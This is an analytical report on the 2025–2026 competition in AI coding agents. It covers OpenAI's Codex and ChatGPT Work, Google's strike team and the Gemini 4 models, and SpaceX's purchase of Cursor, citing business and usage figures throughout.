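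Sottiaux's team started by rewriting the agent in the programming language Rust and separating the part that reads files and runs commands from the part the user sees, rather than by adding features. Rust was an odd choice at the time because models wrote Python and TypeScript much better. According to 龙, in *Codex主管Tibo*, Sottiaux wanted a robust and efficient core, and thought that a single codebase for agent and interface would tangle the two and slow later work. The same core could then run in a terminal, an editor, a desktop app or the cloud. He also lets people use Codex with other companies' models, since the code is public and anyone could copy it and add that support in ten lines.

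Another team, led by Michelle Pokrass, worked on the model. Its members sat beside programmers, noted where the model went wrong, and turned those failures into training tasks. Brockman says the aim was to create training environments that include the mess of real work, such as a user who interrupts in strange ways. The Codex team had already tried to train the cloud version on more than contest problems, but Brockman says the serious effort began in mid-2025.

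GPT-5, released that August, was the first model to benefit. Shipper had tried it in Codex a month before its release and found it fast and clever but timid, because it stopped before the job was done. By then he was giving whole features to Claude Code and walking away until they were finished. Most engineers did not work that way yet, and they wanted the cautious partner that OpenAI had built after its failure in the cloud.

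OpenAI then released Codex as an extension for Visual Studio Code and Cursor, so people could use it in the editor they already had. The extension had 800,000 installs after two and a half weeks, according to *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, and by October its use had grown more than tenfold. Many of those installs can't have led to regular use, because Codex as a whole had only about 600,000 weekly users in January. Still, this was the first sign of real demand outside the company. Embiricos attributes the growth to the move from the cloud to the editor and terminal, according to a summary of a conversation with him in Podcasts Distilled's *Why humans are AI’s biggest bottleneck (and what’s coming in 2026)*. He may be right, but GPT-5 arrived at almost the same time, and the usage figures don't show how much of the growth came from the better model rather than the better product.

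### A desktop app with no code editor

The team put its largest effort into a desktop app rather than into improving the extension and the command-line tool. Sottiaux expected people to run several agents at once, all day, and thought a plain text window would be a poor way to keep track of them.

Four people built the app. Their riskiest decision was to leave out a code editor, so users had to ask the agent to change even a single line. Andrew Ambrosino, who led the work, argued that if users could type code at all, they would expect undo, search, keyboard shortcuts and every other editor feature, and Codex would lose to existing editors. He also said he doubted this decision more than any other. The team was still writing the app in Visual Studio Code, the program it was meant to replace. Every day Embiricos asked the team whether they had used the new app as their main tool, and at first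 everyone said no. When Google released Antigravity in November 2025 with a full editor inside, the team wondered whether it had made a serious mistake.

Ambrosino says the app could not have shipped with the models available in November, however good its design. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the releases around December took AI from doing about 20% of a programmer's tasks to about 80%, though these figures are an impression, not a measurement. His test was to have a model reproduce a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to program. During 2025 this took about four hours and many prompts, and in December it took one prompt.

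OpenAI released the Codex app on February 2, 2026. Users could run agents on several projects at once, watch their progress and automate repetitive jobs. According to *OpenAI launches Codex app* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that over a million developers had used Codex in the previous month. One of them was Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI later hired. He built OpenClaw with Codex and said Codex had roughly doubled his productivity, although he recommended Claude Opus as the model to run inside OpenClaw.

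OpenAI followed within days with a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog soon alleged the release broke California's new AI safety law, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI also advertised Codex during the Super Bowl, and Every's *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent* describes a wave of downloads during the game. Because the app, the model and the advertisement all arrived in one week, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

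### The "side quests" meeting

OpenAI had tried to narrow its focus before. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", the company's term for an order to drop lower priorities and work on one goal. This one focused on ChatGPT and came after Google released a widely praised Gemini model. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman delayed other plans, including advertising. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said there had been several earlier code reds, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). OpenAI kept releasing new products at about the same rate afterwards.

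By March 2026 the pressure came from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported on March 16 that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had spoken to the whole staff in the preceding week. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. She said Anthropic's success with Claude Code and Cowork should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI had to win back programmers and business customers. Altman and Chen were still deciding what to cut, and staff would hear within weeks. Reuters could not confirm the Journal's report (*OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, 2026), but The Information published its own account of the meeting the same evening.

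News outlets disagree about what Simo said next. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* quotes her as saying that OpenAI was acting as if this were a code red, and that "declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense". In PYMNTS and in Futurism's *Code Crimson*, the second remark begins with "I don't think necessarily", which reverses its meaning. The longer version is almost certainly correct, and it fits her first remark, since acting "as if" there were a code red implies that none had been declared. Simo was asking for the urgency of a code red without formally declaring another one.

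Current and former employees told the Journal that in the year before, they had found OpenAI's strategy hard to follow and managers had moved computing power between teams at short notice. The team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was part of the research division even though it ran one of the company's most prominent consumer products.

### Closing Sora

Sora was the largest project OpenAI cut. It launched in September 2025 as an app with a feed of AI-made videos, similar to TikTok's. It reached first place in Apple's App Store but did not hold its audience. At the time of the staff meeting, OpenAI planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, according to Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It had also dropped the ChatGPT plan, according to Field (2026), *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*.

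Closing Sora ended OpenAI's partnership with Disney. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Disney said it respected the decision, according to a statement quoted in OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

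An OpenAI spokesperson said the company closed Sora because of focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI ranked two uses of AI above all others, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems, and didn't have enough computing power even for those. He also said Sora was built differently from the GPT models, so progress on one did little for the other. OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on the GPT technology. This is a reasonable argument for cutting Sora first, but Sora was also a weak product. Field's industry sources said it lagged behind competing video models, and it seems to have used a great deal of computing power for little revenue. OpenAI might well have closed it without any pressure from Claude Code.

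OpenAI cut less than the talk of side quests suggested. Peers reported in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* that the company had already retreated from selling goods inside ChatGPT a couple of weeks before news of the meeting broke. Heath (2026) reported in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* that it intended to keep its Atlas web browser as part of a larger app. The table shows what reporters knew about each project in March and early April 2026.

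| Project | What happened to it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping inside ChatGPT | cut back before the meeting | Peers |
| Sora app and its API | closed | Engadget |
| Video generation inside ChatGPT | planned, then dropped | Field |
| Sora research | continued, but for robotics | Engadget |
| Image generation | kept | Kantrowitz |
| Atlas browser | to become part of a combined desktop app | Heath |
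| "Adult mode" for ChatGPT | still planned in mid-March | Tech Brew |
| Consumer hardware | apparently kept | Tech Brew |

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) argued that OpenAI had started all those projects to find something more durable than a model that rivals can match, and that concentrating on coding did not solve that problem. This is a serious objection, because Codex users can switch to another agent, and Sottiaux himself says he wants to keep them by having the best product rather than by locking them in.

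### From coding tool to office agent

Before it made Codex a general agent, OpenAI had released another one in 2025 that could operate a web browser, but it reportedly lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for. Codex already had users, and OpenAI saw its own staff using it for work other than coding. One communications employee, for example, had connected it to Slack and email to sort through feedback.

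Brockman admitted in the spring that Codex was still hard for non-engineers to use. During setup, they ran into error messages that a programmer would know how to fix. OpenAI planned to combine Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas in one "super app". Embiricos told Heath that he wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them choose between modes. Simo went on medical leave in early April, but the plan went ahead.

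The shift also caused problems inside OpenAI. The Information reported that many OpenAI engineers had gone from two or three code changes a day to more than ten. Each change triggers thousands of hours of automatic tests, which run in parallel on many computers, and the load caused outages in the systems that manage the company's code. Sottiaux says an AI model now scans every pull request at OpenAI for security flaws and blocks any request it flags.

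In July 2026 OpenAI turned the Codex desktop app into the ChatGPT desktop app, though macOS still identifies it as Codex. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on July 9. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, explains that the name covers two products. One runs in the desktop app, works with the user's own files and feels like Codex with a less intimidating appearance. The other runs in the cloud, and people use it through the ChatGPT website or phone app. At the end of August both were open only to subscribers who paid at least $20 a month. These subscribers had to choose between a "Chat" tab and a "Work" tab, the kind of choice Embiricos had hoped to avoid. Sottiaux calls the tabs temporary.

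The cloud product runs the Codex harness on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. Sottiaux says the hard part was making this cheap enough to include in the $20 plan. A similar design failed with programmers in May 2025, but the models had improved a great deal since then, and someone who wants a report or a spreadsheet has no programming setup to recreate in the cloud. The rewrite in Rust probably helped too, because it had made the agent independent of any one interface.

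### What drove the recovery

Codex's growth began before the March refocus. Simo said at about that time that weekly users had roughly quadrupled since January, and they grew about two and a half times over the next twelve weeks or so. Codex added more users after the meeting than before it, but its percentage growth was slower. Fast-growing products usually slow down in percentage terms, so the extra attention may have kept the growth going longer than it otherwise would have.

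Closing Sora can explain even less of the spring's growth. OpenAI announced the closure in late March without saying when the service would stop, and a new model takes months to train and test. The freed computing power may have helped with later models or let OpenAI serve more Codex users over the summer, but OpenAI's statement did not say how much computing power the closure would free.

Better models are the strongest explanation for Codex's growth. The cloud agent struggled partly because its model was too weak, the editor extension took off alongside GPT-5, and the desktop app had to wait for that winter's models. But models improved across the industry, and Claude Code's sales surged in the same months, so some of Codex's growth in early 2026 reflected growth in the whole market. OpenAI also removed two handicaps of its own. Its model had had little practice on real codebases, and its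 product had required too much of users. Without those changes, OpenAI would probably have gained much less from the boom.

Luck and discounts also helped OpenAI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which made some businesses hesitate to work with it, and many programmers disliked several of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers who moved from Claude Code to Codex told The Information that OpenAI's models and app had become better at long, complex tasks. OpenAI was also offering free months and migration tools, so some other developers may have switched because of the price.

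The merger with ChatGPT increased the number of users. Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users by October, about four times as many as in late July. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's figures, use by non-developers had already grown 137-fold by June, which is only possible from a very small base. Many of the new users already paid for ChatGPT and got the agent as part of their plan, so they did not necessarily add revenue. OpenAI also put Sottiaux in charge of ChatGPT, Codex and its API.

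Evidence of a recovery among business customers is weaker. OpenAI placed engineers with consulting firms and large clients to promote its agents, but the result is hard to judge without revenue figures for Codex. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported Anthropic's and Google's shares of companies' spending on direct access to models. Those shares leave 36% for OpenAI and all other providers, down from 39%. Direct access is a different product from a Codex subscription, but a large shift of business customers to OpenAI should still have increased that remainder.

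## How did Google respond when it fell behind?

Google started to catch up later than OpenAI did. In April 2026 news broke that it had formed a "strike team" to improve its models' coding, and in August it changed the leadership of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. In between, it missed several release dates for its best model and lost some of its most senior researchers. The Gemini 4 models that followed in the autumn were much stronger at coding and cheaper than Anthropic's best, and in November Google's agent caught up on the Coding Agent Index. Google has published little about how it trained these models, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered most.

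### Why Google was behind

At first Google's weakness was mostly in coding. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, briefly outperformed every rival and prompted OpenAI's code red over ChatGPT. But *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind engineer who said Google had neglected coding since the summer of 2025 because it was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT. *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026) cites a DeepMind employee who worked on training and gave the same explanation, though these two anonymous sources could be the same person. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding.

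Google was also short of computing power. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who said that Gemini's many project leaders disagreed with one another and that coding ended up with too few resources.

In April 2026 Google offered its coding AI through half a dozen products with different branding, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. These included Gemini CLI for the terminal, Jules in the cloud and the code editor Antigravity. DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Labs, Android and the core engineering group were all pushing AI coding in different ways, and employees were unsure who was in charge. OpenAI once had the same problem but had largely merged its teams by then.

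### The strike team and Brin's memo

Sebastian Borgeaud, a DeepMind research engineer, leads the strike team, according to Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information. He previously ran Gemini's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and code. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, are also involved. The team focuses on long tasks such as writing software from scratch, for which a model has to read files and work out what the user wants, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*.

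In a leaked memo, Brin told staff that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn Google's models into "primary developers". Agentic execution means carrying out a task over many steps, as in the shipping example. A model can answer questions very well and still be poor at this, because small errors add up. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 40-step task 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. The true effect is smaller because real agents recover from some mistakes, but a weakness that hardly shows in a chat can still cause a long task to fail.

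Brin no longer holds an executive title, but one of Cai's sources says he has used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards areas including recursive self-improvement. In April, just after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, he spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged DeepMind to move faster.

Brin also wanted Google's staff to change how they worked. According to heise, he told employees they had to use internal agents for multi-step tasks, and Google tracked their use of coding tools, including one called Jetski, on a leaderboard. A former employee told Bloomberg that managers considered AI use in performance reviews, but that engineers who tried the tools often found there was not enough computing power to run them. Some senior engineers also held code to stricter standards than the AI researchers, who wanted to move as fast as possible.

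### Training on Google's own code

Part of the plan was to train models on Google's private code and use them inside the company. Google keeps most of its code in a single repository, which already held about two billion lines in 2015, according to the Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg. Much of that code relies on libraries and tools that exist nowhere else, so a model trained only on public code hasn't learned to use them. If an engineer asks such a model for code to save a user's settings, it might use a popular open-source database when Google's systems require an in-house one, and the engineer would have to rewrite the code.

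Google can also turn the old bug fixes in its repository into practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers already do this with public repositories, but models have often been trained on those fixes already. Google's private fixes would be new to a model, and no competitor has them. They also come from everyday work in a very large codebase, and OpenAI's early models were trained on too little of such work. Google had some experience with this kind of data by 2023, when its researchers described DIDACT, a method for training models on the company's records of edits, builds and code reviews.

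Google reportedly can't release models trained on this code because it contains trade secrets. Language models memorise some passages of their training data, and users can sometimes extract them with the right prompt. A customer might obtain part of the code that ranks search results or detects fraud. Google could block exact copies, but a model can also describe how a system works without copying its code. Some of what the model learned would also be of little use to customers, who don't have Google's in-house tools. OpenAI had a related problem when it designed Codex Cloud around the standard setup that its own engineers shared.

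Heise notes that internal models can still help Google make better public ones. They can speed up the engineers who build the next Gemini, and their failures show which skills need more training. Google could also train a public model on an internal model's outputs (distillation), but some of the secrets might leak through those outputs. However, Google publishes its model cards when it releases a model, so outsiders may never learn how it tested one that stays inside the company.

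### Missed dates and departures

The strike team did not keep Google's next flagship model on schedule. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. By August, Google had delayed the model by two months because internal tests showed that the model still trailed rivals in areas such as coding, according to Cai. Google released several smaller "Flash" models in the meantime. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the strongest of them ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers on his firm's general intelligence index. He also said that Google's models lagged significantly on coding agent benchmarks.

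These delays don't prove that the team was failing, since it was only a few months old and work on Gemini 3.5 Pro had probably begun before it formed. But The Information reported that Google was giving the team, which had started as a short-term group, a formal structure and a wider task. The team was to change how Google trains its models to make them better at coding and at other work, such as making presentations. Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling their agents for office work.

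In early August, Google was also in talks to buy Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that trains AI agents to write software, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). The reported price of more than $1.5 billion works out to over $40 million for each of its roughly 35 employees.

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership for DeepMind on August 5. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the laboratory, moved from chief executive to chairman. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, so this changed less for Gemini than the new titles suggest, but he also gained the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. According to one of Cai's sources, leaders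 in the cloud division expected him to ease their disputes with DeepMind over Google's scarce AI chips.

Several people who had built Gemini had left by then. Noam Shazeer, one of its leaders, left for OpenAI in June. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team from the startup Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but he was working on AI coding in April, according to Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic's Claude Code amid internal challenges* (2026). In August, Gemini's two original technical leaders, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to found a startup. Google will invest in Dean's new company, according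 to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Rivals offered a lot of money, and shares in a company about to go public could make an engineer rich. Some employees were tired of being behind. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. A few people, including the safety researcher Alex Turner, resigned over Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

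Google disputes that it has a morale problem that affects its models. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offers AI jobs accept. Those figures are compatible with the reports, because an attrition rate counts everyone equally and can fall even while a company loses the leaders of its main project.

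### Claude inside Google

Some of Google's own programmers wanted to use Claude. In April, Google did not allow most employees to use Claude Code or Codex, for security reasons, though they could ask for an exception if they had a business case. Three former employees told Bloomberg that some DeepMind teams already used Claude Code, including people working on Gemini.

By September, more Google engineers could use Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, within a quota, according to a Business Insider report summarised in *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that engineers can use certain outside models alongside Gemini for specialised work.

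This is fairly good evidence that Gemini trailed Claude in coding at the time. Google had strong reasons to prefer its own model, and according to Mowshowitz, many programmers disliked Claude Opus 5. But engineers often want more than one model, because a second can succeed where the first gets stuck, so the demand for Claude doesn't show how large the gap was. Running Claude through Antigravity may also have made the security problem easier to manage, since Google controls that harness and the permissions it grants.

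In October Google offered a similar choice to outsiders. It made Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 available in Antigravity to eligible Google Cloud customers and developers, according to GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026).

### Rival, shareholder and supplier

Google competes with Anthropic but also profits when Anthropic does well. Google has been a shareholder since 2023 and owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court filings that became public in 2025. Later funding rounds will have changed that percentage.

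Google also sells Claude through Google Cloud. In June, Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president there, announced that customers could buy Claude Fable 5 and called it good for advanced software development. Google Cloud now promotes Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest coding projects, the same kind of work that Google's strike team wants Gemini to do.

Anthropic is also a large customer for Google's chips, and announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of them. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that Google has so many buyers for its computing power that its own AI researchers "have to get in line". A chip that serves Claude brings in revenue but can't train Gemini at the same time. Google's cloud revenue had grown by 82%, but Axios reported in July that the company was on track to spend $190 billion in 2026 and that its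 free cash flow, the cash left after such investments, had turned negative. That makes paying customers harder to turn away.

Google therefore loses less than OpenAI does when a programmer picks Claude. If a bank spends $100 on Claude through Google Cloud, Google keeps a fee, and Anthropic may spend part of the rest on Google's chips. Hill-Smith told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it. But Anthropic also sells through Amazon and Microsoft, and Google earns no fee on those sales. And if Brin is right that coding leads to AI that improves itself, Google can't rely on income from cloud fees and chips to make up for a weaker model.

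### Antigravity

Google's main coding agent is Antigravity, which launched in November 2025 as a code editor with a built-in agent. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026) names Varun Mohan as Antigravity's lead. Google hired him from Windsurf in 2025. By April 2026, Kavukcuoglu was working with Google's core engineering group to combine the company's competing coding tools into one system built around Antigravity.

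*The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) takes a new user through a first project. The user asks the agent for a plan before it writes any code, then watches it work. For a website, a second agent can test the finished page in a browser, which catches faults that tests of the code alone might miss. The user then reviews the changes. A sandbox and permissions limit what the agent can do on the user's computer. Antigravity also has a command-line version, and users can run several agents at once.

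Google has put Antigravity into products that many people already pay for or use. In August it added the agent to its Gemini Enterprise subscriptions. IT Brief Australia quotes praise from two customers, the consulting firm Accenture and AirAsia Next, which described uses beyond software teams. Launch-day quotes like these are weak evidence of how well the agent works. Li (2026) reports in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS* that Google built Antigravity into the Gemini app for Mac in October. OpenAI had combined Codex with ChatGPT three months earlier.

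### Gemini 4 and its prices

The same October update brought Gemini 4 Argon. Within days, Google was also rolling it out in Antigravity to AI Pro subscribers, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* (Schoon, 2026).

Gemini 4 Carbon followed at the end of the month. Google promised a "significant leap" in coding, but at first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use the model (Dent, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*). The general release came on November 10. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026), Google called Carbon its strongest model and stressed its performance in cybersecurity and on long tasks. Subscribers to Google's Ultra plans, which start at $99.99 a month, could also use it in Antigravity, where Google was previewing a feature that lets agents divide up a project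 and check one another's work.

Carbon did well in independent tests, but less well on coding than on other work. According to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026), Carbon entered Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index in first place, then lost that position to Claude Fable 5.2 in November. On the Coding Agent Index, Carbon still trailed Claude Opus 5.5. Google caught up on that index only with Gemini 4 Neon, which came out eight days after Carbon's general release.

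Google priced both models well below Fable 5.2. The table shows list prices per million tokens, before discounts for stored text.

| Model | Text the model reads | Text the model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until December 31 | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, until November 30 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from December | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

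Franzen warns that a model with cheap tokens can still cost more if it needs more of them, or more attempts, to finish a job. Neon's list price per token is 38% of Fable 5.2's, but its average task in the Coding Agent Index cost 44% as much ($6.86 against $15.47). Every model in the table costs five times as much per token written as per token read, so the mix of the two doesn't affect the price comparison. This suggests that Neon used nearly a fifth more tokens per task, though the estimate is rough and assumes that both companies discount stored text to the same degree.

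Google can afford low prices partly because it designs its own chips and has large profits from advertising. Outsiders can't tell whether it makes money on Gemini 4 at these prices or is giving up profit to win programmers back. Carbon's first price was announced as a temporary discount. In July, no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, but at the end of November customers there briefly spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's.

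### Did the strike team close the gap?

Borgeaud's team existed by April, and Google said in the summer that it had begun training Gemini 4. The team could therefore have influenced which code the models learned from in pre-training, and it had time to prepare practice tasks for the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The team specialises in long tasks, which Google claims are one of Carbon's strengths.

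But Google changed many other things in the same months. Kavukcuoglu gained more control over DeepMind, and Pichai told investors that Google would keep adding computing power. Antigravity improved too, and Artificial Analysis tested Neon in Antigravity, so Mohan's team may deserve some credit for Neon's score. Running an older Gemini model in the current version of Antigravity would help separate Antigravity's effect on the score from the model's.

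Gemini 4 also improved at much more than coding. In August Google's best released model trailed those of at least five other developers on the general index, and by the end of October Carbon was first. A better model overall would have raised the coding score even without a strike team. Google had taken the general lead once before, with Gemini 3 and no strike team, but coding remained a weakness. This time it caught up in coding too, which suggests that the extra attention helped somewhat.

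The team probably helped, if only because coding had been losing out to other work at Google for computing power and now had Brin's and Kavukcuoglu's support. To measure how much the team helped, Google would have to train the same model with and without the team's data and methods, and it has published no such comparison.

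## What did xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers do?

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, made the most expensive attempt to catch up in coding. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the code editor Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August. Cursor's revenue has kept growing under SpaceX but is still far below the estimated revenue of Claude Code and Codex. Microsoft and Amazon put Anthropic's models into their own coding tools, and Meta worked on a new family of models. Several Chinese developers published models that anyone can run, at a small fraction of American prices.

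### xAI starts again

xAI makes the Grok models and merged with SpaceX in February 2026. By March most of its co-founders had left, and Musk said at a conference that the company was "currently behind on coding", according to Woo and Wayt, in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*. In the same week he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up (Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes the post). The Next Web (2026) reports that he also said xAI's coding tools simply did not work.

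Besides the founders who left, xAI lost dozens of engineers and people who prepared training data, and Musk moved staff from Tesla and SpaceX's Starlink business to fill the gaps, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also went back through old job applications and apologised to people xAI had turned down. Two of the new hires, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, had been senior leaders at Cursor and were to report directly to Musk.

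Programmers had lost interest in Grok too. By April, xAI's weekly volume on OpenRouter had fallen 90% from its peak, to 0.6 trillion tokens, according to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz. He blames competition from Chinese and American developers. OpenRouter's customers change models easily, so xAI's usage probably fell less elsewhere. But they are also the customers a better model can win back fastest, and xAI had not won them back.

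### What Cursor had and what it lacked

Cursor had the business customers that xAI lacked, including more than 3,000 that each paid at least $100,000 a year. According to The Decoder, Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in February to $3 billion at the end of April. Techzine reports about $2.6 billion, which may count only sales to businesses.

Cursor's weakness was that its main suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were also its competitors. Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $200 a month, and their Claude usage costs Cursor $150 at Anthropic's prices. Cursor has $50 left to cover everything else. Anthropic can sell the same usage through Claude Code for less than $200 and still make a profit, because it pays only for the computers that run the model. Tunguz makes the same point about Cursor's margins.

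Cursor had begun to train its own models, called Composer, to escape this squeeze. According to Amplifying, it built them on open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, though Cursor says that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is over 85% its own work, a figure that is hard for outsiders to check. For Composer 1.5, Cursor used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the first version, and for Composer 2 it also added more pre-training. Cursor wrote in April that each increase in computing power had produced a clearly better model, but that it was now "bottlenecked by compute".

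SpaceX had plenty of computing power, since xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis runs on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. So each company had what the other needed, although SpaceX could have rented computing power to Cursor without acquiring the company.

### An option to buy

According to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, gave SpaceX an exclusive option to buy the company on April 19. The merger papers also mention an agreement between the two companies on computing power. SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their work together, according to AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026).

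The arrangement let Cursor start training on Colossus immediately and let SpaceX see how the joint work went before deciding whether to buy the company. If SpaceX would have owed $10 billion for the partnership anyway, buying Cursor cost only $50 billion more than not buying it.

SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June and announced its purchase of Cursor two trading days later. The price was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025, and 20 times Cursor's annualised revenue at the end of April. But SpaceX paid in its own shares, and the stock market valued it at over $2 trillion, so SpaceX's shareholders gave up less than 3% of the company. Paying in shares also preserved cash at SpaceX, which had lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $4.69 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

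OpenAI approached Cursor twice, but Cursor's leaders turned it down, and Microsoft considered a purchase but made no bid, according to a Quartz report cited in Knowledge Hub Media's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60 Billion*. SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed on August 14, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

### What the two companies have made together

SpaceX and Cursor started joint training well before the purchase. Cursor employees worked in xAI's offices for weeks in the spring, and SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model with Cursor "for the past few months" (quoted in The National, 2026). Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that the two companies worked together on Grok 4.5, released in July, and Grok 4.6, released two days before the deal closed. SpaceX aimed Grok 4.5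 at coding, legal and financial work and priced it below its rivals.

These models seem to have improved xAI's position. By August, xAI was ahead of Google on Artificial Analysis' general index, though that index covers much more than coding. Nobody outside SpaceX can tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's people and data and how much from xAI's own work.

Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in sales between August 14 and the end of September, according to a SpaceX filing cited in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Over those 48 days, it earned about $12.7 million a day, or $4.6 billion a year. Amplifying cites a Forbes figure of about $4 billion for June. If the two figures count revenue in the same way, Cursor was still growing in the summer, but much more slowly than in the spring, when its revenue rose by half in about two months. Its revenue was less than a third of TickerTrends'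 August estimate for Claude Code and about half of the one for Codex. The gap in what the companies keep is probably wider, because Cursor pays other developers whenever its customers use their models.

Cursor is also a small part of SpaceX's AI business. It brought in $608 million in the third quarter, or 8% of the business's $7.6 billion in revenue, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX makes far more from renting out computers. Anthropic agreed in May to pay it $1.25 billion a month, which would be about half of the quarter's AI revenue if Anthropic paid the full rate throughout. Google also rents computers from SpaceX, and Techzine puts the two contracts at about $26 billion a year combined.

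Like Google, SpaceX is therefore supplying a rival it is trying to catch. Both contracts have a 90-day notice period, so SpaceX could take the chips back fairly quickly, but it would then lose most of its AI revenue.

### Rivals' models in Musk's editor

Much of Cursor's appeal was that users could choose between the best models from several developers. The purchase put that choice at risk. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12.

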